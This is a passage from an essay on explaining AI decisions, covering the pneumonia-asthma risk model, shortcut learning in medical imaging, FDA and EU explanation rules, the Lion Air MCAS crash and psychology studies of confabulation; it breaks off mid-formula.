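Caruana and colleagues report seeing this rule only in the rule-based system, in logistic regression and in a newer model that they trained themselves, though later accounts, including London's, often describe the neural network as having learned it. They write that if the rule-based system had learned the rule, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". Two years later, Caruana wrote slightly more cautiously that the team was "pretty sure" of it.

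The guess is reasonable, since three simpler methods had all picked up the pattern. Anyone with access to the network could also have tested it from the outside, by changing the asthma entry in a patient's record from "no" to "yes" and seeing whether the predicted risk went down.

The researchers also knew several ways to remove the asthma problem from a network, such as retraining it without asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they didn't know what else was wrong. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. The worry was sensible, since the newer model later showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. The rule-based system had missed both.

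### How the readable model works

The newer model is a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. It predicts the log-odds of death, which is the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving:

log-odds = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *β*₀ is a starting value, and each *x*ⱼ is one of 46 facts about the patient, such as age or temperature. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve, fitted to the data, that turns one fact into points of risk. The last sum covers pairs of facts that matter in combination, and Caruana and colleagues kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The chance of death is 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* is the total. A patient with a total of −2.2 has about a 10% chance of dying. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises that patient's chance to about 23% or more.

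Because the model adds its terms together, a doctor can see that the asthma term is negative and set it to zero or make it positive without changing the other terms. But the records contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care, so the doctor has to choose the new value using medical judgement about how dangerous going without that care would be.

By reading the curves, the researchers also found a data fault unrelated to asthma. The heart-rate curve had a strange shape, and when they investigated, they found that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. Staff had apparently entered zero whenever the rate was normal or nobody had measured it.

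By 2015, choosing a readable model meant losing little or no accuracy. On the records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died, the new model scored an AUC of 0.857. Logistic regression scored 0.843, and two less readable methods, random forests and boosted trees, scored 0.846 and 0.849. Caruana adds that the new model was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks. In the 1990s, choosing logistic regression for its readability had lowered the AUC by 0.02 on these patients and 0.09 on the other set.

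These scores are for the uncorrected model, though. Correcting the asthma term would make the model safer but would probably lower its AUC slightly, because the asthma patients in the test records had also received intensive care and tended to survive.

Readable models also become harder to read in full as they grow. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which someone could read through with some patience. The same method produced 4,456 terms when used to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. In print, Caruana and colleagues showed only the six terms that contributed most to the risk of each of three patients.

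### Was the model wrong, or the question?

London thinks critics have misread this case. The models correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and asthma patients did do better under it. The trouble came from using those predictions to judge who would be safe without that care. No patient's record shows this directly, because every outcome depends partly on the treatment the patient received. London's rule against using a system for tasks it hasn't been tested on would forbid using the predictions this way. He adds that with fuller treatment records, even a simple system would learn that asthma is dangerous for patients who don't get intensive care.

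Caruana agrees with him on the diagnosis and points out that the uncorrected model would be the right one for an insurance company, which wants to know how many patients will die given the care they actually get. Caruana (2022) repeats the point in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*.

So the disagreement is over how anyone would have noticed the mismatch in time. London would rely partly on careful thought about the data and partly on a trial comparing the system with existing care. Careful thought might have been enough, since the doctors explained the asthma pattern as soon as somebody asked, but nobody had asked before the rule appeared. A trial would probably have revealed the problem too, by sending home asthma patients with pneumonia unless their doctors overruled the software. The project was planning a clinical trial, and the networks were the leading candidates for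 it.

Drug companies face the same difficulty, which is one reason they test on animals before testing on people. A readable model can similarly reveal some hazards before anyone is exposed to them. London's argument that the trial is the final test doesn't make this earlier check unnecessary.

### "Lethal prejudice"

London writes that a blanket preference for simpler models, which gives up accuracy for readability, is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that patients gain something in return.

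Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a blanket preference for accuracy can also be lethal. They expect some opaque systems to benefit patients greatly and don't want to ban them. They mainly argue that a more accurate program doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. Its output helps only if a doctor responds to it sensibly, and doctors may ignore software they don't understand, even after watching it perform well. The paper cites research in which this reaction, known as algorithm aversion, is more common when users find the system opaque.

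This is a good objection to judging systems by accuracy alone, which London doesn't quite do. He asks for trials of medical software that measure outcomes that matter to patients, and such a trial would count the harm done when doctors ignored good advice. If the readable system did better, he would have to prefer it. The objection is more useful to designers, who have to decide what to build long before any trial and can't safely assume that doctors will follow the program's recommendations. It also depends on doctors' habits, which may change, since doctors were willing to prescribe aspirin before its mechanism was discovered in 1971.

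Hatherley and colleagues also doubt that choosing a readable model always means sacrificing accuracy. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simpler models often do as well as neural networks when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and blood pressure. The 2015 pneumonia results support her. London's charge doesn't apply when the readable model is just as accurate, because patients lose nothing when doctors prefer it. Rudin's claim is more contested for images. She and her co-author cite several networks that researchers made partly readable without losing much accuracy, but we can't expect a doctor to learn anything from a separate curve for each pixel.

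They think adding a program to explain an opaque network afterwards is a poor solution. The program only approximates what the network does, so the doctor now has to be unsure about both the network and the explanation. One common method highlights the parts of a scan that most influenced the result. A doctor who disagrees with the result learns little from seeing that the right part of the breast was highlighted.

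### Fonts, drains and other people's mutations

Researchers now call this kind of error shortcut learning, and it is common in medical imaging. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, a 2026 review, describes networks from the COVID-19 pandemic that were supposed to find lung disease on chest X-rays. Some relied on the font a hospital used to label its images, on whether the patient had a chest drain, or on whether the patient was lying down, since the sickest patients tend to be X-rayed in bed.

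A 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues suggests how much difference such cues can make. They trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospital systems. It scored an AUC of 0.93 on new images from those systems and 0.82 on images from a third. They also found that a network could identify which of the two systems an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Pneumonia was far more common in one system than in the other, so recognising the system helped predict the diagnosis.

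A University of Warwick study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* found a subtler version of this problem. Fayyaz Minhas and his colleagues examined networks that predict a tumour's biology, such as whether it carries a certain mutation, from a microscope image alone. They analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, bowel, lung and womb cancers, according to CLP, a magazine for clinical laboratories. The networks often scored well, but frequently by relying on correlations between biological markers instead of detecting the marker they were meant to detect. Minhas compares this to judging a restaurant by the length of its queue. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, the researchers think some of these tools are still too unreliable for patient care.

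Unlike a font, the cue in this case is biologically related to what the network predicts. In bowel cancer, a mutation in a gene called BRAF often occurs together with a fault in the cell's system for repairing DNA, and that fault changes how the tumour looks. A network could therefore predict BRAF mutations fairly well by recognising the repair fault. It would be least reliable for patients who have one without the other, and a doctor choosing a drug that acts on BRAF needs to know about those patients. If the network is really detecting the mutation, it should still do well when tested separately on patients with the repair fault and patients without it.

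### What the FDA asks for

American regulators mostly judge medical AI as they judge drugs, by how it performs. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in mid-2025, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Most of the listed devices reached the market after the company showed that its product was as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale, which often doesn't require a new clinical trial. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* notes that the FDA recommends randomised studies, but that studies of past records still outnumber trials that follow new patients.

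The FDA can ask for more when a device has no predecessor. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, the first program allowed to detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image, after a trial of 900 people at ten primary care clinics. The program detected 87% of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those who didn't.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asked companies to describe their model and the data behind it, report performance for different groups of patients, and plan for monitoring after release. It also encouraged them to tell users about the device's limits, but it did not make authorisation depend on explaining how a network reaches its results.

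Explanation matters more when developers want to avoid FDA review. Under a 2016 law, some programs that advise doctors don't count as medical devices if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Programs that analyse medical images can't use this exemption. Congress therefore accepted an explanation as a partial substitute for FDA review. This is close to Chan's proposal that doctors could use opaque advice if they had some independent way to confirm it.

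### Which errors testing can find

Ordinary accuracy tests use records set aside from the same source as the training data, so they miss any shortcut that works equally well in both. Testing at other hospitals is better. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes how researchers at a large academic hospital tested the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals were using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's AUC was 0.63, and it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. It was a type of logistic regression, so the company that owned it could have read every weight, but it took an outside test to show how badly it performed.

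Testing a model at a new hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Fonts differ between hospitals, but good hospitals everywhere treat asthma patients with pneumonia aggressively, so testing the pneumonia models at twenty more would probably have confirmed the asthma rule at each one. To catch such an error from the outside, somebody has to intervene deliberately, as Pfungst did. Changing the treatment would be unethical here, but somebody could change the asthma entry in the record and see whether the prediction changes.

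With 46 facts per patient, testers could have changed each fact in turn, and then all 1,035 pairs, without first suspecting a particular problem. The results would have looked much like the readable model's curves. Testing larger combinations soon becomes infeasible, because even 46 yes-or-no facts can be combined in about 70 trillion ways. An X-ray has no such list of facts, so testers can vary the font only if somebody has thought that it might matter.

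Inspecting a model's internals is most useful for finding errors that nobody has thought of. In the pneumonia model, it revealed the patterns involving asthma, chest pain and missing heart rates without anyone having to look for them specifically. But inspection alone can't show that a pattern is a mistake. The asthma rule looked wrong to people who knew some medicine, and the doctors worked out why it was there from knowledge of their own hospitals that the model didn't contain.

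## The double-standard argument, tested on credit, bail and an air crash

A hospital that rejected the pneumonia networks still had to rely on doctors, and nobody can plot how a doctor weighs heart rate and check the curve for odd shapes. The same problem arises wherever software takes over a decision. When a bank replaces its loan officer with a program, the applicant still faces an opaque decision-maker.

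John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan based the double-standard argument on this comparison in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They think people should have a legal right to an explanation, and they disagree with other writers only about what it should contain. Their argument applies to cases such as a woman whose bank refuses her a loan or a defendant whom a court refuses bail.

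1. She needs an explanation that lets her judge whether the decision was fair and challenge it if it wasn't.
2. When a person decides, a few reasons are enough for this, for example that her debts are too high for her income.
3. Those reasons don't describe what happened in the loan officer's brain, which nobody could describe, and they may not be the real causes of the refusal.
4. A program can supply reasons that are about as informative.
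5. How much explanation she gets should depend on what is at stake for her, whether a person or a machine decides.

So a bank that gives her the program's reasons has done enough, and anyone who also demands to see the program's inner workings is applying a double standard.

Most of the paper's evidence is about how hard it is to know why people decide as they do. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks lenders decide largely on how much they like an applicant in the first few seconds. They also cite a review which found that prejudicial press coverage affects judges about as much as jurors. A judge may settle on a fair outcome first and look for a precedent afterwards, and appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable. The paper also draws on psychologists' experiments on how well people know their own reasons, although Uwe Peters replies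 that stating a reason also commits a person to acting on it later.

Refusing to use an opaque program can do harm. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model on New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. They estimated that it could have cut failures to appear in court by up to 25% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 42% with no more failures to appear. These estimates come from simulations and have the same problem as the pneumonia data, since nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. If the estimates are even half right, courts that reject such a model because nobody can explain it would be jailing many people for no benefit.

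Zerilli and colleagues also answer several arguments for treating machines more strictly. One is that a single program may decide millions of cases. They reply that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, and that wide reach should raise the standard for both. Another is that nobody can dismiss or fine a program, but they think we need such penalties only because people have motives that lead them astray. A third is that committee members have to justify themselves to one another. They reply that a group may accept a poor justification, and cite a 1978 experiment in which Ellen Langer and colleagues had people ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. The request worked better when people added "because I have to make copies", which gives no real reason. Zerilli and colleagues don't mention that this happened only when the favour was small. When the person had 20 pages to copy instead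 of five, the added words made no difference, which gives some hope that groups are harder to satisfy when the decision is important.

Their account of bias doesn't fit trained networks. They distinguish bias permanently built into a system's structure and rules from a milder kind that can be removed by correcting the information. They put a program trained on records of discriminatory policing in the milder class, because they think the data don't alter its structure or rules. But the training data determine a network's weights. If a bail model has learned to rate defendants from one neighbourhood as riskier, correcting one defendant's file won't remove the bias. They are more convincing when they say that developers can retrain a model on better records, whereas a prejudiced person often ignores the evidence.

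### Dennett's three stances

Zerilli and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to say what sort of explanation is enough. Dennett described three ways of explaining and predicting what a system does. From the physical stance, we explain a loan program by the voltages in the computer's chips. From the design stance, we explain it by how it is built and what its parts do. For example, one routine adds up the applicant's debts and another compares the total with her income. From the intentional stance, we treat the program as a rational agent that refuses her because it "believes" she owes too much and "wants" to avoid bad loans. Dennett's test for using such words is whether they let us predict the system's behaviour.

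A mechanistic explanation belongs to the design stance, but taking the design stance doesn't always require knowing the mechanism. Dennett points out that small children can work a video recorder because they know what each button is designed to do, even though they have no idea what happens inside.

People explain one another's behavior almost entirely from the intentional stance. In the paper's example, Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. A complete record of her brain activity would be more detailed but wouldn't help a friend who wanted to know why she didn't come out. In everyday explanations, people pick out one or two important factors, and they usually explain why one thing happened instead of another. Too much detail makes these explanations worse. Since loan and bail programs stand in for people who explain themselves this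 way, Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of the programs' decisions should take the same form.

They take their examples from Reuben Binns and colleagues, who in 2018 described four ways of explaining an automated car insurance quote.

| What the customer learns | Example |
|---|---|
| How much each factor counted | Her age and experience lowered her predicted risk, and her night trips raised it |
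| How similar people fared | 26% of drivers who regularly travel at night got the cheapest rate |
| What happened in a similar case | Claire, 38, made a quarter of her trips at night and had an accident within a year |
| What would have changed the result | With no more than 10% of her driving at night, she would have got the cheapest rate |

Zerilli and colleagues think the first and last are closest to the reasons a person would give. But neither requires treating the program as having beliefs, since we can also say what would have changed a thermostat's behaviour. If anything, this helps their case, because the customer can get something useful whether or not Dennett's stance fits the program.

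The explanation she gets is limited, though. Imagine a lender that requires 60 points, deducts 5 for each missed payment and adds 2 for each year at the same address. An applicant with 54 points would have got the loan with two fewer missed payments, or with three more years at her address. The lender can truthfully tell her either of these, but neither shows whether time at an address should count at all. A lender using an opaque network could produce statements of the same form by changing her application and rerunning the network, but they might be true only of her, whereas the points work the same way for everyone.

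### What European law requires

Zerilli and colleagues believed that regulators were starting to ask for the inner workings of machines. Their best evidence is a 2018 report in which a committee of the UK's House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of deep networks. Its proposal would have made explanation a condition of use, but it was a recommendation and never became law. It also isn't obvious that a full explanation of a decision has to describe the network's parts.

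The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is binding and has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give her side and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Recital 71, an introductory passage, mentions a right to an explanation, but recitals aren't binding by themselves, and academics argued for years about whether the right existed.

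In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that people are entitled to an explanation of how an automated credit assessment used their data. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet then told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that made her look like a very good risk. It claimed that a trade secret excused it from saying more.

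The case fell under Article 22 even though the phone company made the final decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court had already held in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

A court in Vienna had asked an expert what information CK needed. He listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted her to see a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check her own score.

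The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The company also had to explain how it had arrived at the poor rating if that rating differed from the score it sent her. If it wanted to protect a trade secret, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much CK could see.

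A list of every calculation would fail the Court's test, but a statement about which changes would have altered the outcome might pass. The Court does at one point describe a right to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism involved", which sounds like a demand for a mechanistic explanation. But its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that the person assessed must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Zerilli and colleagues had proposed something very close to this six years earlier.

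The words "actually applied" could still be a problem for a lender with an opaque network. The lender can truthfully report what happens when it reruns the network with a higher income. But if it uses a second program to approximate the network's reasoning, it may describe principles that the network doesn't follow. The Court held that complexity is no excuse for failing to explain. The GDPR also requires companies to provide information about the system's logic when they collect someone's data, or soon after obtaining it elsewhere, which will often be before any decision. A lender therefore needs to know something about how its system works before using it on an applicant, though it doesn't need to know what the network's parts do.

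In *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, Hannah Smith (2025) doubts that explanations like CK's achieve very much. She writes about public services, where telling a person why a program denied her benefits may reveal nothing about bias in the data or the commercial interests of the firm that built the program. An applicant would need other people's records to discover that the program was treating her whole neighbourhood badly, which is a good reason for outside audits. An account of the network's parts wouldn't necessarily reveal the pattern either, unless somebody also compared the program's decisions about different groups.

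The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adds a "Right to explanation of individual decision-making", set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*. It applies when an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system for a decision that adversely affects someone, even if a human has the final say. The law firm Cobalt lists creditworthiness assessment among the high-risk uses, and some uses by police and courts also count. The affected person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The request comes after the decision, as with the GDPR.

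The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the AI Act became generally applicable, and the EU did not include it among the provisions it postponed that summer. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the rules for classifying these systems were moved to 2 December 2027. A refused applicant might therefore struggle to use the right before then.

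The duties closest to a design explanation before use also begin in December 2027. Companies selling high-risk systems will have to document a system's general logic and main design choices, measure its accuracy, and make its output clear enough for customers to interpret. A company could satisfy these rules by describing the network's layout, training data, purpose and test results. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires a mechanistic explanation of a network before it can be used.

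### What human deciders have to explain

American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and the rule is the same for a loan officer and a scoring program. The lender has to name the main factors that counted against the applicant, and can't just say that her score was too low. The official commentary says the lender needn't explain how or why those factors counted against her. A federal judge who detains a defendant before trial must also put the reasons in writing, but neither the judge nor the lender has to explain anything about brains.

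Some public officials elsewhere have similar duties. The Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's own administration to give reasons for its decisions. English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, though fairness often requires them.

So Zerilli and colleagues seem wrong about where the double standard is, at least in the law as it has developed. The GDPR does treat machines more strictly, but the difference is in who must explain, not in how deep the explanation must go. If a clerk at the phone company had turned CK away because he didn't like the look of her, Article 15's rule on automated decisions would not have required him to explain why. Giving people refused by a clerk the same right to an explanation would remove this double standard without making any machine less transparent.

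American courts have also been more lenient with software than the argument would lead us to expect. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering, among other things, his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The company that made it kept secret how the program weighed different factors. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016, but required warnings about the program's limits and said the score must not decide the sentence. Although the judge had to give reasons for the sentence, the court didn't make the company reveal its method or require anyone else to explain the score.

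### The crash of Lion Air Flight 610

In 2022, the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard with two replies to Zerilli and colleagues, the first of which is based on an air crash.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing added it to make the plane handle like older 737s when its nose was too high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). Indonesia's accident investigators found that MCAS was taking its data from a single faulty sensor (KNKT, 2019, *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia*). The sensor measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming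 air, and its readings were about 21 degrees too high. The software therefore kept pushing the nose down, and the pilots, who had never heard of MCAS, eventually lost control.

Günther and Kasirzadeh first describe the crash from the intentional stance, in which MCAS "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This is accurate enough, but it doesn't explain why the belief was false or why one broken sensor could bring down an airliner. We need a design explanation for that. They conclude that design explanations are sometimes better than intentional ones, and that Zerilli and colleagues are wrong to always prefer intentional explanations.

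They anticipate the objection that people sometimes need design explanations too. Some people with a neurological disorder swear involuntarily, a symptom called coprolalia. The right explanation of such a person's swearing is neurological. Saying that she wants to insult those around her would be misleading, and it would predict nothing that we couldn't predict from knowing about the disorder. If we explain faulty people and faulty software in the same way, the double standard seems to disappear.

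Günther and Kasirzadeh answer that the two cases differ in practice. Scientists don't yet know how the brain's wiring produces beliefs and intentions, whereas engineers can usually find out how a program is built. Everyone in the debate agrees that decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible, so if software can be made more transparent than brains, we have a reason to require that. Engineers can also change software much more easily than anyone can rewire a brain. This control makes them more responsible for what the software does, and Günther and Kasirzadeh think this responsibility requires a higher standard of transparency. They treat that standard as a default that other considerations can outweigh, such as the benefits of a powerful but opaque system.

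The point about feasibility addresses a question Zerilli and colleagues left open. They accepted that a stricter standard might be right for machines that could do far better than people, but as far as they knew, nobody had claimed that machines could be far more transparent. Interpretability researchers now claim that a network's inner workings are far more accessible than a person's. The coprolalia example is also a good counterexample to the claim that human behaviour never calls for a design explanation. Regulators even require some people to have a physical examination before they can work. American airline captains need an electrocardiogram at 35 and another every year from 40. But the doctor is looking for known faults and learns nothing about how the captain makes decisions.

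### What the crash can't show

MCAS is a poor example of an opaque system. Programmers wrote it by hand, and Boeing's engineers knew that it used one sensor at a time, so they had a design explanation before the aircraft carried any passengers. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) notes that the accident report lists nine contributing factors. One is that, because of mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react, Boeing considered a single sensor acceptable and the design met the certification requirements.

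A better test might have exposed that mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to unintended MCAS movements in a simulator, but had not simulated the faulty sensor that could cause them. A faulty sensor also set off several other warnings, so the pilots in flight faced a much more confusing situation than those in the simulator. Boeing knew the mechanism but lacked adequate behavioural validation, the reverse of the situation with a trained network that has passed its tests.

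The same aircraft had the same trouble on its previous flight, the night before. The crew noticed that the nose kept going down by itself, switched off the motor that was moving the tail, and landed safely. They didn't know that MCAS existed, but it was enough to know which system was misbehaving and how to disconnect it. However, KNKT found that they recorded the fault incompletely, and nobody fixed it before the aircraft took off again.

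Günther and Kasirzadeh show that investigators needed a design explanation after the crash, but it doesn't follow that anyone needs one before using a system. Companies were able to stop selling thalidomide without understanding how it caused harm.

An explanation after a failure isn't always enough, either. By the end of 2018, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew how a faulty sensor could set off MCAS. That December, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the problem wasn't fixed. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board, and the aircraft was grounded worldwide within days, as The Independent reports. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors. It pushes the nose down only when both readings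 show that it is too high, and only once each time that happens.

The crash supports a better argument than the one Günther and Kasirzadeh make. Investigators could trace the fault quickly because they could read the software, and Boeing could then correct it and check the correction. If a trained network caused a similar crash, its developers might never learn why. They could retrain and retest it, but they would be less sure that they had removed the fault rather than just changed the conditions that trigger it. Anyone releasing such a network can foresee this, so it seems reasonable to ask them beforehand how they would investigate a failure, what records they would keep and whether they could switch the system off. A developer could meet these demands without a mechanistic explanation.

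The argument from control also applies better to MCAS than to a network. Günther and Kasirzadeh write that we can design algorithms the way we like, but a developer who retrains a network to correct one error may introduce another. Developers are still responsible for what they release, and they can retrain or withdraw it. But a bank can also retrain or replace its loan officers, and we don't usually infer that it must understand their brains. Responsibility gives both the bank and the developer a reason to prevent harm, and how much they need to know to do so depends on the case.

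Finally, the two papers are partly about different demands. Zerilli and colleagues ask what a bank or court owes the person it turns down. Investigators needed an explanation of MCAS to try to prevent another crash, and we can't infer from that what a refused applicant is owed.

### Features that match no human reason

The second reply is that some networks have no intentional explanation to offer. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that picks out photographs of dogs. It has 1,200 inputs, x₁ to x₁₂₀₀, each giving the colour of one pixel. Inside the network these combine into features, and one of the features that decide the answer might be:

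x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

The formula is only an illustration. Some features in real networks correspond to edges or patterns of colour, but this one doesn't correspond to anything we have a word for, so we can't say what the network "believed" when it relied on it. We might discover that it would have given a different answer if the second pixel had been blue, but that might not hold for the next photograph. Dennett allows talk of beliefs only where it reliably predicts behaviour, so Günther and Kasirzadeh think it is inappropriate here.

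If researchers built a second program to translate the feature into familiar terms, nobody could check the translation, because nobody knows what the feature means. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such networks "proper" black boxes and conclude that we can explain them only from the design stance.

This misreads Dennett. His test applies to the behaviour of the whole system and doesn't require us to find each belief among the parts. If the network is right about 98% of photographs, we can predict its answers very well by treating it as believing there is a dog whenever there is one, whatever the network's internal features look like. We predict people's behaviour in the same way, without knowing anything about their neurons. The prediction fails for the other 2%, and Dennett agrees that we often have to turn to the design stance to explain mistakes. A refused applicant who suspects a mistake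 may need that kind of explanation.

The problem is also less serious for loans than examples with photographs suggest. Income and missed payments mean something to us, unlike a single pixel. Even if a credit network combines them into features that nobody can name, the bank can still tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if her income had been €3,000 higher. The Court of Justice thought that this kind of information might be enough for CK. The reply is stronger for a credit model that uses thousands of obscure inputs, such as how someone moves a mouse across a web page.

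The claim that a network's features match no human concept is meant to support the double standard, but it also makes that standard harder to defend. Günther and Kasirzadeh say that we can still explain these networks from the design stance. But to explain a network mechanistically, we would have to say what each feature contributes. If the features match no human concept, that will be hard for the same reason that it was hard to name the network's beliefs. Requiring such an explanation before use would then amount to banning the network. Researchers can investigate whether the features really are meaningless to us, and a unit that looks incoherent may turn out to be responding to several things that each make sense.

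## Asking people and language models why they chose

The double-standard argument depends on the claim that the reasons a loan officer or a judge gives for a decision may not be what caused it. Psychologists call a sincere but false account of why one did something confabulation, and they have been collecting examples since the 1970s. Confabulation is hard to detect because a researcher has to find the real cause without relying on the person's word.

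### Stockings, detergent and a teacher's accent

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* gives the shares, from left to right, as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, and adds that a 2006 replication had mixed results. In the original study, no one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone said no when the interviewer asked directly whether it could have mattered.

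The evidence that position affected people's choices comes from the group as a whole. If position made no difference, about 13 of the 52 people would have chosen the pair on the right, but about 21 did. Nobody can say which of the 21 would have chosen differently if the stockings had been in a different order, so some of those who denied the effect may have been right about themselves. But anyone who named a difference in quality was wrong, because there wasn't one.

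In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made students more likely to say Tide. Across eight such cues, the frequency of the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Both may well have been true, and Nisbett and Wilson concede that people in their studies may often have been right that something else mattered more than the influence being tested.

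Other students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was friendly in one version and cold in the other. Students who saw the cold version disliked him, and most found his accent irritating. They insisted that the accent had made them dislike him, but the experiment showed that disliking him had made them find the accent irritating.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that we explain our own choices mostly as an outsider would, by relying on general ideas about what causes such choices. They asked 152 students to read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage describing a baby's filthy crib. The passage had no measurable effect on how moved the students were. Yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the scene's impact, and those who hadn't read it predicted much the same. On this theory, people often explain their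 choices correctly, but only because the real cause is often the obvious one.

The two psychologists chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they say their studies don't show that people could never be accurate. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have also misread the stocking study. According to the paper, introspection concerns the process of deciding, but sceptics wrongly expect it to reveal what caused that process, and they also confuse it with reasoning and remembering. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't much help a woman who has been refused a loan, because she wants to know what caused the refusal and can only ask afterwards.

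### Defending a choice you didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to secretly hand over the other photograph instead.

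People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once. Including people who later said they had noticed something raised the figure to at most 26%. People who could look for as long as they liked noticed more often than those who had two or five seconds, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike.

Some of the reasons people gave must have been false. For example, some people said they had chosen a face for its dark hair when they had actually chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that still fitted their original choice, such as praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Independent raters found that people defended the swapped faces with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the faces they had chosen.

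The trick rules out reasons that describe a picture the person had turned down, but it doesn't reveal why anyone preferred the original face. It also depends on people losing track of what they chose, which a loan officer with the refusal in front of him is unlikely to do. The raters' result is more relevant to him, because it suggests that an applicant can't tell an invented reason from a true one by how it sounds. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading, in which confabulation is normal and truthful explanation needs to be proved. Their experiment doesn't establish this, since invented reasons could sound just like true ones even if most reasons were true.

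### When people get it right

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues measured how accurately people explain their ordinary choices. They recruited 300 Americans for each of three studies. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or, in one study, two films. A table listed nine facts about each option, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants reported how much each fact had influenced their choices.

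To find out how much each fact had really counted, the researchers worked backwards from the choices. The standard model gives each option a value:

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

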